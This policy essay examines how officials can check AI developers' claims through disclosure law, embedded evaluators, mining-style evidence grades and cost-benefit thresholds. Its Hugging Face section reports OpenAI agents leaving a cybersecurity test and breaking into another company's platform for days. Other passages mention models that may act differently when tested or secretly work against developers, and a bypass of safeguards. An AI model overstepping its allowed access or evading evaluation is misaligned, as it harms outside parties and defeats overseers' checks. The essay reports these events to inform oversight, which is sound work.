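A track record also depends on who made the claims and what incentives they had. Amodei and Clark made their early predictions at OpenAI, so it is unclear which company should get the credit. Anthropic was private when Amodei made his code forecast. It is now publicly traded, so it has more to lose from a false figure and more to gain from an exciting one. Claims made before such a change deserve less weight.

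Scoring developers can make their claims vaguer. Redwood worried that criticising Amodei would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and it promised to praise those who made them. An official who publishes a list of failed forecasts should also show how many checkable forecasts each company made. Otherwise a company that made none will look best.

A successful warning can also look like a failed forecast. If a developer predicts that criminals will use its next model to attack hospitals, and the hospitals fix their systems in time, the attacks won't happen. The official should score such a forecast on whether the model could have done what the developer feared.

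Scoring past claims hardly works for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 90% if the first forecaster were right and 99% if the second were. Such a decade would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1, even though their estimates differ tenfold. A record of claims about robotaxis or lines of code helps even less, because it concerns a different kind of event.

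## Obtaining the evidence behind a claim

Past claims are a poor guide to an unprecedented one, so officials will eventually want the evidence for the claim itself. The developer holds nearly all of that evidence and sometimes has good reason to publish it voluntarily. When it doesn't, officials can rely on a few new laws and on outside evaluators who work inside the company.

### When silence is bad news

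In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a company with good evidence tends to publish it. In their models, unlike in cheap-talk models, the company can stay silent but can't fake proof.

Suppose a developer's system has a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants officials to think it is as strong as possible. If officials assumed that a silent developer had an average system, at 0.5, every developer with a stronger one would publish its test results. Only developers below 0.5 would then stay silent, so officials would learn to assume that a silent developer's system was at 0.25 on average. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing, and this would repeat until only the weakest had nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, officials would need no disclosure laws,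 since they could assume the worst about any developer that stayed silent.

People don't always treat missing information as a bad sign, even when buying salad dressing. The economist Alan Mathios compared supermarket sales before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Nearly all the low-fat dressings already had labels, while most of the fattiest had none and lost sales once they had to carry one. Shoppers had evidently not assumed that an unlabelled dressing was high in fat. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin later found that players in laboratory games were also not suspicious enough of people who withheld information.

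Unravelling also stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose that publishing the evidence costs the developer 0.1 on the same scale. A developer at the boundary t gets t − 0.1 by publishing. By staying silent it gets t/2, the average of everyone below the boundary. It is indifferent when

t − 0.1 = t/2

so t = 0.2, and the weakest fifth of developers stay silent. If proof costs 0.3, the weakest 60% do. At 0.5 or more nobody publishes, and silence reveals nothing.

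For a frontier developer, the main disadvantage of disclosing its evidence is that rivals would learn from it. In the simple model this harm is the same for every developer, but the strongest result may reveal the most to rivals, so a leading developer's silence doesn't necessarily mean its results are weak.

Officials may also be unsure whether the developer has any evidence, a problem that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. A company with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test. If q is the probability that the developer has no evidence, and publishing is free, the boundary in this example is

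t = √q / (1 + √q)

If the probability that a developer has no evidence is q = 0.25, then among developers that do have evidence, the third with the weakest can withhold it and pass as having none. Even with q = 0.04, the weakest sixth can. An official should therefore ask whether a test exists before asking for its result. A developer that admits to having the result but withholds it can no longer claim that it has nothing to disclose.

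When a developer withholds its test results, an investor may suspect that the system is weak, and a safety official may suspect that it is dangerous. Instead of withholding everything, the developer can publish its benchmark scores and leave out its risk tests.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reduces the uncertainty about which tests exist. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising those assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

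The law also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If Anthropic had never mentioned Model 2, which it didn't plan to release, this summary might have been the state's only information about the model's risks.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

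Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about this kind of risk or how they manage it. The state doesn't need to prove that an investor lost money or that the developer intended to deceive, as someone suing under Rule 10b-5 would. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it will catch few sincere forecasts. It covers exaggeration as well as understatement, so a developer that invented a danger to impress customers could be breaking the law. The ban probably wouldn't cover a boast about how fast AI is improving the company's research, unless the company linked that speed to a loss of control.

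New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*).

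Oversight under the European Union's AI Act starts earlier, at training. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The law presumes that a model this large poses systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model directly or through independent experts, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026.

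| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public gets | Safety framework, report with each new model | Safety framework, report with each new model | Summary of training data |
| Officials get | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | Notice of very large models; technical documents on request |
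| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the EU's code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's rules are the most useful for testing a claim, because the Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its questions. But they apply to models that a developer puts on the European market. If a developer uses its best model only in its American offices, the Commission may have no model to test.

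Officials outside these bodies have access to less evidence. California exempts the confidential reports from its public records law, though it lets state officials pass incident reports to other agencies and the federal government. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. The FTC can demand information under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act without alleging that anyone broke the law. It used this power in September 2025 on companies that offer AI companion chatbots, and could use it to demand the records behind frontier developers' productivity claims.

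### When the public and confidential accounts differ

A developer that has to describe the same system to investors, customers and several governments may give descriptions that don't match. Pao, Brien and Quinn, lawyers at Cooley, which advises technology companies, call this a "dual misrepresentation risk" because a mismatch can violate both an AI law and an older law against fraud.

The main example is the robotaxi company Cruise. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It also had to report what had really happened to federal and state regulators, and the full account came out only after California suspended its permit. When investors sued, the judge compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements. At that early stage, the differences were enough to support claims that the statements were false and that the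 company knew it.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company wrote in the private version that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed "plausible". Both statements can be honest, since a best estimate just under 2 leaves a real chance that the true figure is higher, but they would give a reader different impressions.

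A confidential report should contain details that would help a thief or a rival, so it will normally be more detailed than the public account. Officials should worry when the two support different conclusions, or when the confidential report contains a doubt that the public account leaves out. Someone has to read both to notice this. At present, SEC staff review the prospectus while emergency officials in Sacramento receive the risk summaries, and nothing requires them to compare the documents.

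The lawyers advise companies to use the same vocabulary everywhere, to check public statements for words like "all" and "fully", and to record the factual basis for each claim before making it. Officials would welcome these practices, but the lawyers also suggest using plain, nontechnical language in public because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. If developers follow all of this advice, their public claims will become harder to check even as their confidential reports become more precise.

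### Proposals for the SEC

One way to narrow the gap is to bring AI into the regular reports that listed companies file. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity. Under that rule, a listed company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, using Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events. Listed companies must also describe in their annual report, Form 10-K, how they manage cyber risk.

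Strauss and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. The SEC would publish guidance on which AI matters are material, add an item to the 8-K for AI incidents, and require a section on AI strategy, risks and oversight in the 10-K. Their examples of incidents include major outages, errors that force a company to compensate many customers, and the loss of a model that the business depends on.

One study collected 7,856 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned AI. Almost all concerned business deals and financial results rather than risks. The study argues that companies have reported attacks faster, and in a form that investors can compare, since the cybersecurity rule came in.

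Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against the cybersecurity rule, and some of their objections apply to AI too. One of them, Hester Peirce, warned that detailed disclosures could help hackers choose their targets. AI developers would similarly say that detailed disclosures could help rivals and thieves. Companies also over-reported at first, and in May 2024 SEC staff had to ask them to stop using the new item for attacks that weren't material. The four-day reporting deadline runs from when a company decides that an attack is material, not from the attack itself, so a company can delay its report by deliberating slowly. The rule does forbid unreasonable delay in deciding.

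A bigger difficulty is that AI capabilities often arrive gradually, whereas a cyberattack happens on a particular date. Nobody could name the day Claude began to write most of Anthropic's code. Strauss and colleagues leave capabilities out of their proposal. They would have companies report the effects on operations, customers or finances, because legislators and courts already understand those. This makes the proposal easier to enforce but of little use for checking a claim that transformative AI is near.

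They recognise that their proposal also wouldn't cover private companies. In 2012 Congress raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register from 500 to 2,000. They would reverse that change and close related loopholes. When they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. Anthropic has since listed its shares for its own reasons, so the loophole now matters mainly for OpenAI.

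The SEC could require a listed developer to state whether anything it has told a safety regulator materially contradicts what it has told investors. The statement would usually be a single sentence, but an executive would have to certify it. This narrower rule might do more good than a new section of the annual report, which would probably fill with boilerplate as the risk factors section did.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

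Laws give officials access to documents, but few officials could tell from a training log whether a claim was true, so they need outside evaluators. Until recently, developers mostly let these evaluators test only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also don't measure how well a company monitors the models its own staff use.

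In September 2026 both leading developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR sent six people, who were given company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

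Five days later, METR published a review under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication and that they had worked only from the company's internal report. Under the new terms there is no veto, as Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

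OpenAI followed on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looked a lot like contract work.

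Two of the OpenAI assessors have published their terms in some detail in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | August to October 2026 for the first large assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
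| May see | Internal tools and data, with "employee-like" access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
| May publish | Its conclusions, with no company veto | Two reports; remarks by staff only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo finds other proof | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
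| Company may remove | Any non-public information, in the first large assessment | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May say that cuts affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's evaluators can see more than OpenAI's assessors can. Transluce stated that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak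 to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The comparison is closer on publication. Apollo's rule against cutting a finding because it is unfavourable is stronger on paper than the broad right that Anthropic had. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company will read everything. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models withholds information about the models the public knows least about.

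Anthropic has already used its right to remove evidence. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment, held about fifteen staff interviews, and took no payment beyond free use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public therefore had to trust METR's expert judgment that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate.

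On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report. A week later White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full version or the missing information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

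The refusal is understandable in a letter to a committee of politicians. It would be harder to justify to a regulator with a secure reading room and a legal duty of secrecy like the one bank supervisors have had for generations. California's SB 53 already requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents they publish under the law, so the state's attorney general could subpoena them.

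METR has also tried a method that reveals no secrets. When it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in March 2026, the company had cut five passages and given a reason for each. METR (2026) read the missing text and checked the reasons. It judged four to be fair and would have reworded the fifth. It also thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it qualified this for one of them. An official who can't see the evidence can at least ask for this kind of outside check, which shows whether "trade secret" is the real reason for a cut.

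All these arrangements are voluntary. The developer chooses who gets access, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and either company could decline to renew. An evaluator that wants to return next year has some reason to soften its criticism. Ownership matters too. Mowshowitz relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an official should still ask whether any evaluator is discussing a sale or a large contract with the company it assesses.

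### What mining companies have to prove

Mining regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A small company announces that it has found a rich mineral deposit, its shares soar, and only the company has the samples.

In the 1990s the Canadian company Bre-X said it had discovered an enormous gold deposit at Busang, in Indonesian Borneo. By early 1997 it was claiming 71 million ounces, and the stock market had valued the company at about C$6 billion. Then an American partner drilled its own holes and found almost no gold. That May the Canadian consulting firm Strathcona reported that someone had been adding gold to the samples before they reached the laboratory. Mining companies normally keep half of each drill core so that others can test it later, but Bre-X had crushed nearly all of its core.

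Canada's securities regulators responded with National Instrument 43-101, which took effect in 2001. It applies to almost anything a mining company tells the public about the size or quality of a deposit, including press releases, websites and speeches. The company must classify a resource as inferred, indicated or measured, depending on how much sampling supports it, and can't add inferred ounces to the other two categories. It must state any speculative target as a range, with a warning that the target is conceptual.

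A qualified person must also prepare or approve the information, and the company must name that person. A qualified person is an engineer or geologist with at least five years of experience who belongs to a professional body that can discipline its members. For important announcements, such as a first resource estimate, the company must file a full technical report within 45 days. In some cases the report's author must be independent of the company.

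The rule hasn't made mining claims reliable. Ontario's regulator reviewed 50 technical reports in 2013 and found shortcomings in about 80% of them. But the rule has made disagreements visible. That same year Strathcona, the firm that had exposed Bre-X, resigned from a project run by Pretium Resources in British Columbia. It said the deposit contained no valid gold resources, although another firm had estimated millions of ounces. Pretium disclosed the dispute and its shares plunged. A large test sample then yielded more gold than Pretium had forecast, and the mine opened in 2017, though its early grades disappointed. Strathcona had been too pessimistic, but investors had learned of its doubts in time to take them into account.

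The graded categories would carry over well to AI. An AI version might look like this, with claims that developers have already made.

| Mining category | What supports it | Possible AI equivalent | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration target | A theory, with a range | A forecast from a trend | AI handling tasks that take people weeks in 2027 |
| Inferred resource | A few samples | Staff estimates and anecdotes | The poll in which Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain |
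| Indicated resource | Enough samples to plan a mine | An internal measurement with a written method and saved records | Claude's 80% share of merged code, if the records support it |
| Measured resource | Closely spaced samples | A result that outsiders have reproduced | Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which outside mathematicians checked in November 2026 |

Anthropic could then report an inferred fourfold gain without anyone mistaking it for a measured one. Mining's ban on adding categories together would also carry over, as would the duty to name a responsible person. The ban would stop a developer from combining a measured share of code with a guess about research speed into one impressive number. Bre-X crushed its core samples, leaving no intact core for others to test, and its case shows why developers should have to keep their evidence. A developer that deletes its test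 transcripts should lose the right to quote the score.

Other parts of the mining rules would not carry over to AI. Geologists broadly agree on how closely to space drill holes, but nobody agrees on how many tests establish that an AI can do research. AI evaluators have no professional body that could expel a careless member. A developer may also replace a model before a 45-day report on it is finished, whereas a gold deposit stays in place. Some models seem to notice when they are being tested and could behave differently as a result, which a rock sample can't do. Secrecy is also a harder problem, because a rival that reads how a developer trained its model can copy the method. A miner usually holds the legal rights to its deposit, so rivals can read about the gold without being able to dig it up.

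The mining rule also protects only investors, and its checks begin when a company makes a claim. It would have done nothing about a company that found something dangerous underground and kept quiet.

### Which documents to request

Officials who ask only for "the evidence" may get a slide presentation. They will do better to name the documents they want, which will depend on the claim.

- For a share or a rate, such as the percentage of code that AI writes: the script that calculates it, the rule for attributing work to AI, the monthly figures from before AI tools arrived, and a list of what the company excluded.
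- For a test score: the exact model version, the computing power used, every attempt including the failures, the full transcripts, and any contract with the people who wrote the test.
- For a staff survey: the questionnaire, the number of people who received it, and the anonymised answers.
- For a forecast: the version that the board saw, the assumptions about computing power, and the company's earlier internal forecasts with their outcomes.
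- For a model that is "too dangerous to release": the test results, the messages and minutes from before the decision, and a list of who has access anyway.
- For a statement that a model is safe: a list of every risk test the company ran, its log of incidents, and the summaries it sent to regulators.
- For a claim that outsiders confirmed a result: the evaluator's contract, the access it asked for and didn't get, and a log of redactions with a reason for each.

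## Choosing a response when the claim may be hype or a real warning

Documents take weeks to arrive and may not show whether a claim is true, so officials often have to choose a response while still unsure. They may respond to a claim that proves untrue (a false alarm) or fail to respond to one that proves true (a missed warning).

### How sure an official needs to be

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C the cost of a measure, and B the harm that the measure would avert if the claim were true. The official pays C either way and gains B only if the claim is true, so on average the measure is worth taking when pB is greater than C. That means

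p > C/B

The US judge Learned Hand made the same comparison in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody aboard. He reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the damage it guards against multiplied by the chance of that damage.

Suppose a true claim would lead to a harm of 500 if nobody responded, and a measure costing 20 would avert a fifth of that harm, or 100. The measure is worth taking only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds 20/100, or 20%. In an earlier example, Bayes' rule gave a probability of 14% for a developer's announcement, and an official who accepts that figure should wait. Dividing the cost by the whole harm would give a threshold of 4% and lead the official to act, but this is a mistake because the measure can't avert the whole harm.

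The official could also test the claim first. Suppose an evaluation detects a true claim 80% of the time and wrongly supports a false one 10% of the time. Out of 700 such claims, 100 are true, and the evaluation supports 80 of those and 60 of the 600 false ones. After a positive result, the chance that the claim is true is 80/140, or 57%, and the official should act. After a negative result, it is 20/560, or about 4%, and the official should wait.

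A positive result makes the measure worth 57 − 20 = 37 on average, and positive results come up in 140 cases out of 700, or 20% of the time. A negative result changes nothing, since the official was going to wait anyway. So the evaluation is worth

0.2 × 37 ≈ 7.4

and the official should pay up to that much for it.

The same evaluation would be worth most, about 11, to an official whose initial estimate is exactly at the 20% threshold. It would be worth nothing to one who starts below 3% or above 53%, because neither a positive nor a negative result would move the estimate across the threshold. Delay also reduces its value. If the result came so late that the measure could avert only 50 instead of 100, the evaluation would be worth 1.7.

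### Two false alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in stages until November, when it published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

This false alarm did little harm. Governments took almost no action, and researchers waited nine months for a model that soon looked primitive. By the rule, a precaution that does so little harm is justified even if the warning has only a small chance of being right. The fear was also reasonable about language models in general, since spammers did adopt them once they improved. The greater harm may have been to the credibility of later warnings, because sceptics still bring up GPT-2 whenever a company calls a model too dangerous to release.

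The US response to a swine flu alarm in 1976 did more harm. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people were vaccinated from October, but the pandemic never came. Health officials stopped the programme in December, after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, and about 30 people died.

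The rule doesn't condemn the vaccine itself. Those deaths come to about 0.07 per 100,000 people vaccinated. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 67 Americans per 100,000, so a vaccine that halved a similar toll would have saved about 34. On deaths alone, the threshold was

0.07 / 34 ≈ 0.2%

or one chance in 500, and in March the danger probably looked greater than that. The calculation leaves out the money and the damage to public trust in vaccines.

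The officials mistakenly treated making the vaccine and giving it to everybody as one decision. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the health secretary in 1978, criticised them for deciding on both in March without settling what evidence would change their minds. By October the virus had caused no outbreak beyond Fort Dix, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak.

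### A missed warning

Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, first complained to the SEC about the money manager Bernard Madoff in 2000. His 2005 complaint listed about 30 red flags and called it "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. H. David Kotz, the SEC inspector general who led the inquiry into the agency's failure, told the Senate that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, yet its staff never checked with an independent party whether he was trading at all (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009).

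Three SEC staff members discounted Markopolos partly because he was a competitor and not Madoff's employee or investor, according to International Business Times' *SEC told to fully probe complaints to bust fraud*. Staff also suspected he was only after money because he had mentioned a bounty. In the record of the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz explained why this made no sense. Markopolos could have earned a bounty only if Madoff was front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders, and he had called that unlikely. Someone after the bounty would have argued that Madoff was front-running.

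Examiners could have exposed Madoff's fraud with one letter. They drafted a request for trading records to the brokers' regulator, the NASD, but never sent it because they thought the records would take too long to read. The reply would have been very short, since Madoff wasn't making the trades he reported. If the letter had cost $10,000 in staff time and would have saved investors only $1 billion, it would have been worth sending at any chance of fraud above one in 100,000.

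The SEC's examinations of Madoff were weak, but he cited them to reassure hesitant investors, and Kotz found that this encouraged more people to invest. A developer could use a shallow government test of its model in the same way.

Varma argued in *The SEC Madoff Investigation Report* that, contrary to how the staff had acted, complaints from rivals and other interested parties are the best leads a regulator can get. A competitor knows the business and has a reason to look closely. Officials who drop a developer's warning because it might win the company customers or favourable rules repeat the SEC's error. Officials should give the developer's word less weight, but they still have to check any claims in the warning that can be checked.

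AI claims are often harder to check than Madoff's, since no clearing house keeps a record of what a model can do. But the easy step comes first in both cases. Kotz was also considering requiring staff to record why they dropped a complaint and who made the decision. The same requirement would work just as well for a developer's warning.

### Whether false alarms dull later responses

A false alarm may make people ignore the next warning. The best evidence on this comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more than otherwise similar tornadoes elsewhere.

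Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and did not find that false alarms made them less likely to respond to tornado warnings. The actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Most residents had little idea of the real rate, and the average guess was 39%.

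Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing. About 30% of the people in Lim's survey lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, and this lack of variation made an effect harder to detect. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, questioned people within a month of a storm. Like Lim and colleagues, they found that residents didn't know the actual false alarm rate, but in their study the rate did predict what residents had done. On balance, the effect is probably real, at least for tornadoes.

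Officials can add this cost to the rule. If a public false alarm does extra damage d by weakening the next warning, the measure is worth taking when

p > (C + d) / (B + d)

With d = 10 in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 20% to 27%. A private letter to a developer doesn't cause this damage, because nobody else sees it.

Weather forecasters now want more evidence before they issue a tornado warning, and as a result they miss more tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter had calculated that the harm from more false alarms and the benefit from longer notice were about equal, so forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other. They need better forecasts, just as an official judging a developer's claim needs better tests.

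Forecasters can also reduce the time people lose to each alarm. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under county-wide warnings. The weather service has since begun warning only the area in a storm's path. Similarly, a measure aimed at one feature of an AI model causes less disruption than a ban on the whole model.

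### The response to Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, saying the model was dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It shared the model with about 20 organisations so they could fix their systems, and later with about 150, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Governments had to decide whether the danger was real.

The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the institute's job was to measure the capability, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could do a year earlier. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in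 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated the attack would take a person 20 hours.

The institute's simulated networks had no defenders working to stop the attack, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested in May, finished the same attack 6 times out of 10 and a second simulation 3 times out of 10. Officials could now accept the claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The institute's advice to organisations was modest: install updates, control access and keep logs.

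The US government took longer to respond and then moved abruptly. On June 2 the president signed an order inviting developers to submit powerful models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing. The order ruled out compulsory licences, which David Sacks had opposed, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). A week later Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 for selected customers and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, for the general public. On June 12 the Commerce Department banned all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it cut off everyone.

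The government's reasons for the order are still unclear. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a different worry, that a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos. A developer can address the first problem by repairing the safeguard, but the second calls for better checks on who has an account. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Anthropic complained that the order lacked specific detail, so the company had to guess which problem to fix.

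The UK tests showed what Mythos Preview could do when its operators asked it to attack, but not whether Fable's safeguards would hold or who was using Mythos 5. An official who had read the results might have supported the ban because of a danger the institute had never measured.

The order also hurt defenders. Foreign security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and the European Union lost access days after Anthropic offered it. Defense One (2026) expected the shutdown to complicate US agencies' plans to use the models. In the rule's terms, the ban raised C and lowered B because it removed part of the protection it was meant to provide. HSF Kramer also described a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access.

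On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the department's letter, which also gave access to those organisations' foreign employees. The department lifted the ban altogether on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the policy volatile and said the uncertainty was bad for both investors and security.

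Nobody outside the government can tell whether the 18-day ban was a false alarm, since officials may have had secret evidence. The ban may have prevented harm. But officials published no test that a repaired model had to pass, so other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar ban.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted several days. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack.

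Within weeks, on August 4, a group of attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that they told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection law. OpenAI answered that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give governments a technical report.

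*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI was testing the agents internally. For that reason, Apollo Research argued that testing finished models could not have caught the attack. The voluntary review the president set up in June would have had the same weakness.

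When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company in 2025, the agreement required an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The Hugging Face break-in still happened, so evidently somebody needs to inspect how a company carries out such requirements.

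California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. No court has ruled on the suit yet. The state will probably argue something close to Learned Hand's comparison, that stronger safeguards would have cost OpenAI less than the harm it should have expected.

The suit may also make developers more afraid that plaintiffs will quote their written warnings against them. Prosecutors could limit this effect by seeking lower penalties for companies that reported a danger early and acted on it.

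### A ladder of responses

Officials can start with modest steps and take more demanding ones as the evidence grows, rather than choosing between ignoring a claim and banning a model. The time limits in this example are only suggestions.

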